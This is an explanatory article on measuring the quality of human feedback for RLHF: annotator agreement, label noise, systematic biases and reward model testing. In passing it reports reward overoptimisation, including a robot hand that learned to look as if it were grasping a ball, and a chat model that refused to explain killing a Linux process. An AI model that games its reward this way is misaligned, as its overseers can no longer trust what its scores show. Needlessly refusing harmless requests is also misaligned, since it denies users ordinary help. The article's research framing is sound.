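# Metrics for how well human feedback can be learned from and optimised against

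## From human judgements to a trained model, and where quality can be measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Engineers use it when nobody can write down a formula for success. No equation defines a tactful reply or a good summary, for example, but most people can read two summaries and pick the better one. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, it said it had trained the model with RLHF, which has since become one of several training stages. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes two others. In one, the language model imitates example answers, and in the other, it practises on problems, such as mathematics, where a program can check the result.

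In standard RLHF, human judgements are used to train a reward model, which scores answers, and the language model is then trained on those scores. This process can fail at several points. People may contradict one another or agree on something false. The reward model may learn the wrong pattern from sound judgements. It may also score ordinary answers correctly but fail on the odd ones that the language model starts producing because they score well. Researchers have metrics for each of these failures, some of which can be calculated in a spreadsheet, while others require a full training run.

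### Comparisons and the reward model

Feedback is usually collected as comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and judges which is better. Labellers often also record how strongly they prefer it, on a scale of five or eight points, but Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that early work that collected such ratings still reduced them to a binary choice for training. The preferred answer is not necessarily good, since both may contain errors and the label records only which one the labeller judged better.

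Engineers then fit a reward model, a model that gives any answer a numerical score. They usually build it from a language model by adding a small layer that outputs one number for a prompt and an answer together. The comparisons contain no such numbers, so something has to connect scores to choices. That something is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the probability that a judge prefers answer A, with score r(A), to answer B, with score r(B):

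P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Equal scores give 50%. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73%. Read literally, this means people judging the pair 100 times would choose A about 73 times. The formula treats the other 27 choices as noise around a real difference in strength.

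Fitting penalises the reward model for giving low probability to the labeller's choice. The penalty for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average penalty over the whole dataset, and engineers commonly stop after a single pass through the data to keep the reward model from memorising it.

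The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both, so that A has 11.2 and B has 10.2, leaves the probability at 73%. The added amount can vary between prompts, as long as every answer to the same prompt gets the same amount. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), a paper on training a language model from comparisons without a separate reward model, defines two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. Equivalent reward functions predict the same choices, so no number of comparisons can distinguish them.

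If a reward model gives a score of 4 to an answer to a cooking question and 2 to an answer to a legal question, that does not show that the cooking answer was better. The raw scores of two different reward models also cannot be compared until they are put on a common scale.

Doubling the scores to 2.4 and 0.4, however, raises the predicted probability from 73% to 88%, even though the ranking stays the same. A metric based only on rankings won't reflect this change, which may still affect the next step of training.

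### Optimising the policy

The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over the answers it might give to a prompt. Engineers use a reward model in two main ways to get better answers from the policy.

The simpler method is best-of-n, in which the policy produces n answers, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the top one without changing any weights. The reward model only has to rank the best answer first, so adding a constant to every score or multiplying every score by a positive constant does not affect the outcome.

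Policy gradient methods do change the weights. The policy produces answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores each whole answer, and the update makes answers that scored above the policy's average more probable and those that scored below it less so. The cycle then repeats with fresh answers from the altered policy. Engineers usually add a charge for moving too far from the starting model, which already writes fluent text and which they do not want to wreck. The policy then maximises

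average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting policy

where KL divergence is a measure of how far the two distributions have moved apart. To compute it, take the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the new policy and its probability under the old one, and average that over the new policy's answers. The number β sets the price of movement.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, the starting policy gives each a probability of 50%, and the scores are again 1.2 and 0.2. The best policy under this objective weights each answer by its starting probability times exp(r/β). With β at 1, the better answer gets 73% of the probability, at a KL divergence of 0.11. Halving β raises that share to 88%, but the KL divergence rises to 0.33. Doubling the scores would have the same effect on the policy as halving β, so the scale of a reward matters here, although it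 did not for best-of-n. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the policy unchanged, because it multiplies both weights by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are turned back into probabilities. *Direct Preference Optimization* gives the general result that equivalent rewards lead to the same optimal policy.

OpenAI's 2022 system InstructGPT, whose recipe later work followed, used about 10,000 example answers for the imitation stage, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the policy, according to Lambert.

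### What makes feedback good, from the model's side

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and condenses the many ways they discuss feedback quality, such as noise, fatigue, richness, reliability and cognitive load, into seven qualities. Two are human-centred. Expressiveness is whether people can convey what they mean, and ease is how little effort it takes them. Two are interface-centred. Definiteness is whether the system captures the feedback along with its uncertainty, and context independence is whether the feedback would still hold in different circumstances.

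The remaining three answer the question that matters for training, namely how well a model can be optimised on the feedback.

Precision is the degree to which repeated judgements of the same thing agree. Researchers can estimate it by collecting the same judgement more than once and measuring how much the replies vary. Metz and colleagues expect comparisons to be relatively precise, since choosing between two given answers leaves less room for variation than writing an ideal answer from scratch.

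Unbiasedness is the absence of systematic error. If every labeller on a project picks the longer answer, their precision is perfect, but the feedback is still bad and collecting more of it will not help. Metz and colleagues describe high precision as closeness to an underlying correct value, but repeated labels cannot establish that closeness, because a shared mistake also produces consistent labels. Detecting bias requires something outside the labels, such as a set of answers whose correct ranking is already known.

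Informativeness is how much a judgement adds to what the reward model has already learned. A comparison between a clear explanation and gibberish will be precise and unbiased, but the reward model learns nothing from the thousandth such pair, even though the same comparison might have been useful at the start. Informativeness therefore depends on the state of the reward model as well as on the judgement. Metz and colleagues list several ways to estimate it, including training multiple reward models and looking for the answers on which they disagree.

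Precision and unbiasedness both depend on treating a label as a more or less accurate measurement of a reward inside the person who gives it. Metz and colleagues adopt this picture but add in a footnote that there is extensive discussion of why it does not hold in general. In another footnote, they allow that a true reward may not exist where people judge by subjective and possibly inconsistent preferences, as in matters of taste. The objection matters in practice because, if two people disagree about which poem is better, assuming a single hidden reward means treating one of them as a source of noise, when both may be reporting their preferences accurately. Elsewhere in the framework, Metz and colleagues distinguish between variation in repeated answers from one source and real differences between sources, but the two can't be told apart in a dataset with one anonymous label per pair.

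It is also a conceptual framework, checked by building software around it and interviewing experts. These checks can show that the categories are usable, but testing whether a dataset that scores well on them yields a better model requires training runs.

### Three points of measurement

Lambert and Calandra argue in *The Alignment Ceiling* that a good score at an early stage does not guarantee a good final model. The reward model, the policy and the final evaluation each have their own objective, and nothing in the mathematics ties these objectives together, though practitioners tend to assume they are correlated. Training can appear to go well at every stage and still produce failures like their example, a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to kill a Linux process, apparently confusing a computer program with a living thing.

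So the measurements have to be taken separately, at three points.

| Point of measurement | What a metric can detect there | Data it needs | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judgements | Disagreement between labels; systematic error | Repeat labels on the same pairs; for bias, some pairs with a trusted ranking | Labellers' time, and experts' time for the trusted ranking; no model training |
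| The reward model | Failure to predict judgements that it did not train on | Comparisons kept out of training | One reward model training run, plus the labels given up for testing |
| The reward model with a policy | Scores that mislead once a policy is optimised against them | Fresh answers from the policy, judged by people or by a reference reward | Sampling many answers, often a full optimisation run, and new labels if people judge |

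Informativeness does not fit neatly in one row. It is a property of judgements, but most ways of computing it need a reward model.

The first row is cheaper than the others but still expensive. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000, with batches arriving weekly over about six weeks, and expects teams to throw out more of the early batches than of the later ones. That is a good reason to measure agreement in the first week, while the instructions to labellers can still change.

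The usual metric in the second row is ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons that the reward model orders as the labels do. Lambert and Calandra put its practical maximum in early work at 60 to 75%. Accuracy is easy to measure, but it is also easy to read too much into, because the test comparisons resemble the training comparisons, while optimisation pushes the policy towards answers that resemble neither. Lambert advises collecting comparisons on-policy, meaning on answers from the model about to be trained or a close relative. This narrows the gap at the start of optimisation but cannot close it, because the policy keeps changing.

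### Why experiments replace people with a model

The third row contains the most important question, and human comparisons are poorly suited to answering it at scale. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a policy's answers beat the starting model's, and expects a win rate close to 50%. With 2,500 human comparisons, the standard error is one percentage point, which is barely enough to detect a true win rate of 52%. Measuring the policy at ten stages of training takes 25,000 comparisons, and each reward model tested needs its own set.

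In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) got round this by using a reward model in place of the human. The six-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT provided what later work on metrics calls the reference reward, the reward taken as true when a metric is computed. They had this model label 100,000 pairs of answers from a policy, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred, and kept 10% of the pairs for testing. They trained smaller reward models, with between three million and three billion parameters, on the rest. Their scores were the proxy rewards, the learned rewards that training maximises. They then optimised against the proxies, by best-of-n and by policy gradient, and scored the resulting answers with the reference reward.

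Researchers can now get a true score for every answer by running a model, so they can see the two rewards diverge, which scattered human judgements would show much less clearly. Gao and colleagues found that the reference reward rose at first and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising, a stage that researchers call overoptimisation. Because scores have no natural zero, Gao and colleagues shifted each reward model's scores after the experiments so that the starting policy averaged 0, which made the curves comparable.

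Replacing human labellers with a reference reward leaves out some of what makes human feedback difficult. Labels that always follow the higher score have perfect precision, so such an experiment cannot show how much harm labellers do by contradicting themselves. The reference and proxy rewards in this study were also both GPT-3 models, and the authors worry that correlation between reward models could keep the results from carrying over to people. The main limitation they name is that the set-up cannot detect any mismatch between the labels and what people want. They illustrate this with an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. When a reference reward replaces the labeller, any behaviour it scores highly counts as success, even if people would not want it.

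I would still take a curve measured against a stand-in over no curve at all, 

### A team with 10,000 comparisons

Suppose a team about to train an assistant has paid for 10,000 comparisons between answers from its current model. For 500 of the pairs, it also asked a second person to judge without seeing the first label. It has set aside 1,000 comparisons for testing, which leaves 9,000 to train the reward model.

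Nine thousand is small next to InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts, but probably not too small to be useful. Gao and colleagues found that reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and that all of them improved with more data after that. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference. Their labels were free of noise, though, so a team using human labels will probably need more than 2,000 comparisons before its reward model learns much.

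The team can use the 500 double labels to estimate precision before training anything, and the 1,000 held-out comparisons to test the reward model afterwards. It has no way to measure unbiasedness yet, because two labellers who both favour long answers will agree with each other. To measure it, the team would have to pay an expert to rank some pairs carefully. The team also has no data for the third point, because all 20,000 answers in its dataset came from the model before optimisation, and the answers needed to judge whether the training worked do not exist yet.

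## Measuring whether repeated judgements agree

The team with 10,000 comparisons can start with the 500 pairs that two people labelled separately. Suppose the two labels match on 370 of them, or 74%. That figure means little until the team knows how often labels would match by chance, whether the 130 mismatches are mistakes, and if so, how many wrong labels they imply.

### Asking again

The most direct way to check a person's judgement is to ask them the same question twice. The gap has to be long enough for them to forget their first choice, and the order of the two answers should be swapped so that a habit of clicking on the left isn't mistaken for consistency. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged comparisons again after three days and chose the same answer in 68.0% of 75 cases. Where they had first called one answer only slightly better, they chose it again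 in 17 of 29 cases. The sample is small, but consistency was low enough that the researchers tested their models only on comparisons where someone had called one answer much better.

Asking several people once each is what the team did. The result mixes each person's own inconsistency with any lasting differences between people.

A team can also measure error directly by planting items with known answers among the real ones. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of bias in language models that grade answers, used attention checks in which the researchers had damaged an answer so that it deserved a low score. Anyone who repeatedly failed these checks was removed from the task. A separate team with more expertise also labelled 210 ordinary items as a reference. These reference labels are worth the expense because a person who spots every damaged answer can still be guessing when choosing between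 two good ones.

### Agreement beyond luck

Percent agreement is the number of matching labels divided by the number of pairs with two labels. Two people tossing coins would reach 50%. Cohen's kappa subtracts this luck:

kappa = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Here A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each labeller uses each label. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If both of the team's labellers choose the first answer half the time, C is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 50%, and kappa is (0.74 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.48. If both chose the first answer 80% of the time, C would be 68%, and the same 74% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.19.

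Kappa is hard to use when nearly all the labels are the same. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators checked 200 pairs of test materials. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed on 99.5%, but chance alone would also have produced 99.5% agreement, so kappa was 0. There were too few rejections to show whether the annotators could agree on one, so the score doesn't mean they did badly. *Play Favorites* also reported raw agreement for this reason (all three raters agreed 81% of the time), and reporting both numbers is sensible.

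Krippendorff's alpha handles more complicated arrangements:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The chance figure comes from pairing labels at random across the whole dataset. Alpha works with any number of annotators per item and with missing labels, and the researcher can choose how to measure the distance between two labels. Alpha is also 0.48 for the team's balanced pairs.

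*HelpSteer2* (2024), which describes an NVIDIA dataset with about 1,000 annotators, uses Cohen's kappa because the same people rarely labelled the same items. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), which studies how similar two answers seem to people, uses alpha partly because its annotators did not all label the same items. Alpha is the better fit when annotators rotate, because Cohen's kappa assumes the same two annotators throughout, each with their own labelling habits.

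If labellers also record how strongly they prefer an answer, a small disagreement should count for less than a complete reversal. Quadratic-weighted kappa does this by squaring the distance between labels, so a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one. Alpha has an ordinal version for the same purpose.

The natural measure for ratings is the variance of repeated scores for the same item, or its square root, the standard deviation. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, describe an annotator who scored the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a routine greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions, a standard deviation of 45 points. *NaijaS2ST* (2026) used standard deviations for repeated items in a survey on speech translation, while *Contrastive ESA* (2026), on written translation, used the average gap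 between two scores for the same text. Either measure should be compared with the spread of scores across different answers. A typical gap of five points is harmless if those scores range from 0 to 100, but not if they all fall between 70 and 80.

Metz and colleagues expected comparisons to be more precise than ratings, and *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) supports this expectation for aesthetic judgements. The correlation between one annotator's ranking and the group's ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 with comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 with ratings. Raters also used the scale very differently. One gave the lowest or highest score 10% of the time, and another 81%.

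### From agreement to an error rate

To turn 74% agreement into an error rate, the team needs a model of how errors happen. The usual one, which *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) calls the standard random noise model, flips each true preference with one fixed probability below a half. Call it e. If two annotators err independently, their labels match when both are right or both are wrong:

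A = (1 − e)² + e²

Solving for e gives

e = (1 − √(2A − 1)) / 2

When the agreement rate A is 0.74, √(2A − 1) is 0.693 and the error rate e is 15.4%. The error rate is lower than the 26% disagreement rate because only one of the two labels has to be wrong for them to disagree. With 500 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for e is roughly 13 to 18%.

This rate limits what any test on single labels can show. A perfect reward model, one that always ranks the better answer higher, would score only 84.6%, because the other 15.4% of the test labels are wrong. A reward model that is right with probability a gets credit when it and the label are both right, and also when both are wrong:

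measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

For a model that is right 80% of the time, this comes to 0.677 + 0.031, or 70.8%. Reversing the formula gives the correction:

a = (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e)

So a team that measures 70.8% can compute (0.708 − 0.154) / 0.693 to recover 80%. The practical maximum of 60 to 75% that Lambert and Calandra gave for early reward models may be partly due to the labels.

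The correction assumes that the reward model's mistakes are unrelated to the labellers'. A model trained on the same people's judgements may well have learned some of their mistakes, which would make the corrected figure too high. The correction also magnifies sampling error, here by a factor of 1.44.

Collecting more labels raises the ceiling. A majority of three is wrong when two or three of the labels are wrong:

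3e²(1 − e) + e³ = 6.4%

A perfect reward model would then score 93.6%. This would take 2,000 extra labels for the team's 1,000 test comparisons, assuming each comparison has one label now.

### Published agreement rates

Agreement in real datasets is often lower than the team's 74%. MultiPref contains 10,461 comparisons, each with two labels from crowdworkers and two from experts. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), its 227 annotators included experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of items. Annotators could also declare a tie, so they would have agreed by chance well under half the time. Still, a team that needed an agreed expert verdict on each pair would have lacked one for half the dataset.

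NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a high weighted kappa of 0.890 for about 40,000 comparisons, each given three to five labels from a pool of more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. The team calculated it after keeping only the three labels that agreed most closely on each comparison and dropping comparisons where even those three were more than two points apart. Some of the agreement reflects good recruitment and training, but this selection guaranteed some of it.

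The previous dataset in the series shows how much such choices matter. *HelpSteer2* reports a weighted kappa of 0.465 for initial helpfulness scores and 0.706 after the vendor's quality checks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual annotations, including those on items that the published dataset had left out for high disagreement. They converted the scores into preferences and got 0.389. The same statistic for MultiPref was 0.268. For preferences collected directly on HelpSteer2's answers, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports 0.843 after removing outliers and wide disagreements, and 0.878 after also removing ties. Comparing datasets by kappa therefore requires knowing what data each figure excludes.

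*TaP* (2025) reports close to 80% agreement among human annotators on 300 randomly chosen samples, and more than 90% among language models doing the same task. The models are consistent with one another, but models with similar training could easily make the same mistakes.

Estimates of the error rate differ for HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human comparisons from 2022. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of its labels are noisy, while *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of 20 to 30%. Under the single-rate model, two annotators would agree only 52% of the time if the error rate were 39%, and 68% of the time if it were 20%. Repeated labels could settle which estimate is right, but *Whose Gold?* found that few datasets keep every annotator's label.

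Labels with low agreement can still be useful for some purposes. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) reports low kappas among its assessors and points out that people can disagree about individual prompts and still favour the same model overall.

### What noise does to the reward model and the policy

Randomly flipping labels at a single rate mainly makes a reward model less confident. If two answers' scores differ by 1, people should choose the better answer 73% of the time. Flipping 15.4% of the labels lowers this to 66%, and a reward model fitted to the flipped labels would still rank the better answer first, but by 0.66 instead of 1. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a particular class of training losses preserves the ranking under noisy labels, and that a reward with the right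 ranking is enough to improve a policy.

With limited data, noisy labels also make the ranking worse. *Two Minds Better Than One* flipped 20% and then 40% of the training labels for a three-billion-parameter reward model and tested it on a separate benchmark, RewardBench. With training on Skywork-Reward, a carefully filtered dataset, accuracy fell from 83.9% to 69.4% and then to 60.6%. With training on HH-RLHF, it fell only from 66.5% to 65.8% and then to 64.4%, perhaps because the model had learned so little from the original labels that it had less accuracy to lose.

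*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found a gentler decline. Average accuracy on RewardBench fell from 84.3% to 75.7% when half of the training labels were replaced with random ones, and to 53.2%, about what guessing would give, when all of them were. Replacing a label at random is milder than flipping it, because some of the replacements will be right.

There is less evidence about the trained policy. *Two Minds Better Than One* trained reward models on different parts of HH-RLHF, optimised a policy against each, and had GPT-4 compare the policy's answers with example answers. On the helpfulness data, the policy won 40.7% of comparisons and lost 21.6% when the reward model was trained on the half of the pairs that were easiest to fit. It won 32.0% and lost 25.0% with the full dataset, and won 25.3% and lost 47.4% with a half made up of ambiguous pairs. These results don't show that wrong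 labels made the full dataset worse than the easiest half, because pairs that are easy to fit also tend to have a clearer difference between the answers.

Deliberately flipping labels gives cleaner evidence, and it had a smaller effect. When the same researchers trained policies directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, flipping 20% of the labels lowered the win rate (counting ties as half a win) from 86.0% to 83.5% on helpfulness and from 71.0% to 69.5% on harmlessness.

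In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied best-of-n using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the reference reward. Drawing labels from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, rather than always preferring the higher-scoring answer, changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. The best reference reward the policy could reach still grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The fit was slightly looser, and they suspect that noisy labels need more data before the pattern shows clearly. The noise falls mostly on close pairs, where choosing the wrong answer lowers the reward only slightly.

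### Hard pairs and shared mistakes

The 15.4% figure assumes that errors are spread evenly over the pairs, but they are not. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), two of the researchers each judged which of two answers a described student would prefer, for 204 comparisons. They agreed on 55% of the comparisons that were hardest for a language model and on 82% of those where it was most confident. *CleanRM* (2026) gives an example of why agreement varies. An answer that breaks an explicit instruction clearly loses, whereas a choice between a practical answer and an empathetic one can go either way. Some labelling scales hide this ambiguity. Lambert notes that a scale with an even number of points rules out ties, so people who see no difference have to choose one answer.

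Suppose, as an extreme case, that nobody mislabels 48% of the team's pairs and the other 52% are coin tosses. Two labels would match on all of the clear pairs and half of the others, which again gives 74% agreement. The average error rate is now 26%, and a majority vote doesn't lower it, because three coin tosses are no better than one. As long as errors are independent and nobody does worse than chance on any pair, 74% agreement is compatible with any average error rate from 15.4%, which is what the usual formula gives, to 26%.

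Shared mistakes, such as a common preference for longer answers, are worse because they count as agreement. The table shows what the team's 370 matches could mean.

| Assumption about the errors | Average label error | Score of a perfect reward model | Error of a majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rate for every pair | 15.4% | 84.6% | 6.4% |
| 52% of pairs are coin tosses, the rest clear | 26% | 74% | 26% |
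| Everyone is wrong on 10% of pairs, with one rate for the rest | 25.8% | 74.2% | 17.3% |

The agreement equation also has a second solution, an error rate of 84.6%, because people who are wrong that often agree with each other as much as people who are right that often. Solutions above 50% can't be dismissed, because *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found that human labels contradicted the reference reward in 60% and 55% of comparisons in two datasets for a simulated robot hand. Independent errors at 60% would produce the same agreement as errors at 40%. Only a comparison with something outside the labels could distinguish the two, and even then, people may have been judging something that the reference reward leaves out.

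### Mistakes or different values

These calculations all assume that one answer in each pair is better. *Diverging Preferences* provides the main evidence against this. It found that people preferred opposite answers, in more than a trivial way, in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. In samples from each dataset that the researchers classified by hand, the most common cause was how long or detailed an answer should be, which played a part in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones. Factual errors and broken outputs played a part in 14% and 24% respectively. The classification is itself a matter of judgement, with a kappa of about 0.59 between the researchers, but the gap between these two kinds of cause is too large for that to explain.

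If they are right, filtering for agreement removes more than mistakes, and a team that drops contested pairs is left with little data on how blunt an answer should be or when to refuse a request. Majority labels cause a related problem because they give a three-to-two split the same training signal as a unanimous vote. *Diverging Preferences* found that standard reward models favoured one answer about as strongly on contested pairs as on pairs where people agreed.

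One response is to model the disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* trained reward models on every annotator's label to predict a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score. This improved their ability to distinguish contested pairs from agreed ones by 0.16, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) replaces the majority label with the fraction of annotators who preferred each answer. With two labels per pair, that fraction can only be 0, a half or 1, so the approach works better with more labels. Other methods give each annotator or group its own parameters, which requires a record of who labelled what.

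Ghafouri and colleagues object that all of these methods assume people have preferences to model. They examined 44 cases in which someone gave the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart. They judged 57% to be non-attitudes, meaning answers from people with no real opinion, and 32% to be preferences that people had made up on the spot. Fitting a personal reward model to someone's non-attitudes would only preserve the noise. However, these shares are weak evidence of how common non-attitudes are in the whole dataset, because they cover only the inconsistent cases.

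A drawback of removing inconsistent annotators is that it can change the overall ratings. In a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent annotators scored prompts 13 points higher on a 100-point scale, and that filtering out the inconsistent ones reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This may be partly arithmetic, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering produces a better reward model.

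The team can find out whether its labellers disagree because of slips or because of lasting differences by asking them to repeat some of their own judgements. Two different labellers match 74% of the time. Suppose each labeller matches their own earlier choices 90% of the time. If slips were the only cause of disagreement, two different labellers would also match about 90% of the time, so most of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between people. If labellers matched themselves only 74% of the time, there would be no sign of such differences, and separate reward models for different groups would waste money. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity*, the study of similar answers, found the first pattern. Its annotators were highly consistent with themselves, but alpha between them was only 0.33 for similarity of meaning.

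Annotators who consistently disagree with each other may still be reading the instructions differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive, and both will pass every consistency check. Clearer instructions would resolve that disagreement, but not one caused by different values. Wang and colleagues had annotators explain each choice in a sentence or two. Such notes could help distinguish the two causes, and reading them for 130 mismatched pairs is a small job.

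## Measuring systematic errors in the judgements

Two labellers who always pick the longer answer would agree on all 500 of the team's double-labelled pairs. The error rate estimated from their agreement would be zero, even if the shorter answer were better in 200 of the pairs.

Collecting more labels doesn't remove a systematic error, because averaging cancels only errors that go in different directions. Say people choose the longer of two equally good answers 57.4% of the time, when the right figure is 50%. In 100 such pairs, the longer answer's share of wins will usually fall within ten points of 57.4%, and in 10,000 pairs within one point.

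### Checking labels against a trusted ranking

As Metz and colleagues suggest, the team can use a reference set with known rankings to estimate its labellers' bias and then correct new feedback. The overall error rate on such a set mixes bias with random slips, so the team should check whether errors are more common for some kinds of answer. Suppose an expert ranks 200 pairs and finds the longer answer better in 100 and the shorter one better in the other 100. The labellers agree with the expert on 90 of the pairs where the longer answer is better, but on only 66 where the shorter one is. If all 44 errors were random slips, about 22 would fall in each group, but the labellers made 10 in the first and 34 in the second. The gap of 24 percentage points has a standard error of 5.6, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With 200 rankings, the team could easily miss a gap of five points.

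A cheaper reference set consists of answers with deliberate flaws. Wu and Aji (2025), in *Style Over Substance*, had crowd workers, experts and language models judge such answers, and found that answers with factual errors were rated higher than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Rating each quality separately noticeably improved the language models' judgements, especially of factual accuracy. It made no significant difference to the crowd workers' judgements, so a team can't assume that a more detailed rating form will fix the problem.

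### Order, time and rating scales

Position bias is the easiest to measure, because an answer's position doesn't affect its quality. If the software places the answers at random, the left one should win half the time. With 10,000 labels the standard error is half a percentage point, so a 53% win rate for the left is clear evidence of bias. Showing the same pair in both orders also reveals which verdicts depend on the order. Random placement turns the bias into ordinary label noise. Without random placement, a team that always puts its new model's answers on the left would overrate the new model.

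Labellers' habits can also change over time. Metz and colleagues point out that people may judge the same thing differently depending on what they have just seen and how much they have learned about the task. To test for this, researchers can have labellers judge the same 200 pairs of answers in the first week and the last. If they prefer the longer answer in 100 pairs in the first week and 130 in the last, their judgements have drifted, although this doesn't show which week's labels were better. Repeating the same pairs is a better test than comparing the first thousand labels with the last thousand, because the answers being judged may have changed too.

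People tend to give more positive than negative feedback on rating scales, according to studies that Metz and colleagues cite. An average rating of 4.2 out of 5 doesn't prove this bias, because the answers might be good. If trusted experts give the same answers an average of 3.5, the bias is 0.7 points. When one person rates two answers, a constant bias doesn't change the difference between the ratings (4.7 and 3.7 differ by as much as 4 and 3) unless it pushes both to the maximum of 5. Bias also distorts the comparison when a generous person rates one answer and a strict person rates the other. Subtracting each person's average rating corrects for differences between raters only if they all rated answers of similar quality.

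### Regressing choices on length and formatting

Length and formatting need a different method, because the team can't assign them at random to answers that already exist. The usual tool is logistic regression, which fits the log-odds of a choice, meaning the natural logarithm of the probability that a labeller chooses answer A divided by the probability that they don't:

log-odds(A chosen) = a + b × (extra words in A, in hundreds) + c × (extra formatting in A) + d × (A's advantage in quality)

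If A is always the answer on the left, a measures position bias. Suppose there is no position bias, b is 0.3, and two answers are equally good and have the same formatting, but one is 100 words longer. The odds that the longer answer wins are exp(0.3), or 1.35 to 1, which is a probability of 1.35 / 2.35, or 57.4%. If it were 300 words longer, the log-odds would be 0.9 and the probability 71.1%.

The regression can also remove the length effect from a result. If a model's answers win 62% of comparisons while being 200 words longer, the log-odds of winning are 0.49. Subtracting 0.6 for the extra length leaves −0.11, so the model would win about 47% of comparisons at equal length.

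If the length differences have a standard deviation of 100 words, 10,000 comparisons would give b to within about 0.04. With 500 comparisons, the margin would be about 0.18, too wide to distinguish a modest bias from a serious one.

The quality term is difficult to measure. An expert could score every answer, but that is expensive. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes an alternative for Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. The regression estimates one overall strength for each model alongside the effects of length and formatting. Controlling for style changed the ranking of the models. According to Arena, which now hosts the analysis, length was the dominant style effect and formatting was secondary. The analysis first put the features on a common scale, because an effect per 100 words can't be compared directly with an effect per bullet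 point. The ranking in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) also controls for how long an answer took to load, which can affect votes without affecting the answer.

### Testing the reward model on pairs that differ only in style

A reward model fitted to biased labels may learn the bias in full, learn only part of it, or exaggerate it. The team can check by using the reward model to score pairs of answers with the same content but different styles. Differences between Bradley-Terry scores are log-odds, so they are comparable with the regression coefficients. If 100 extra words raise the score by 0.3 on average, the reward model has learned the labellers' length effect in full. A rise of 0.6 would mean it has doubled the effect.

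Most published tests instead count how often a reward model prefers the answer with the suspect feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite answers so that they exaggerated length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness, one at a time. It tested four reward models on 100 pairs of answers per feature and had three people judge each pair. The skew rate is the share of pairs in which the reward model prefers the exaggerated answer, and the miscalibration rate is the share in which it disagrees with the human majority.

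The human judgements made a large difference to how severe the biases looked. Models preferred the list version 89.5% of the time, but people liked the lists too, so miscalibration was only about 15%, compared with over 50% for jargon and vagueness. The flattery results show why both rates are needed. Reward models chose flattery about as often as people did, but often in different pairs, so miscalibration was 40.6%.

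These rates can make a reward model look far more biased than people even when it has learned people's bias exactly. A reward model that adds exactly 0.3 to the score for 100 extra words will prefer the longer of two equally good answers every time, for a skew of 100%, while individual people choose the longer answer 57.4% of the time and majorities of three choose it 61% of the time. The average score gap avoids this problem.

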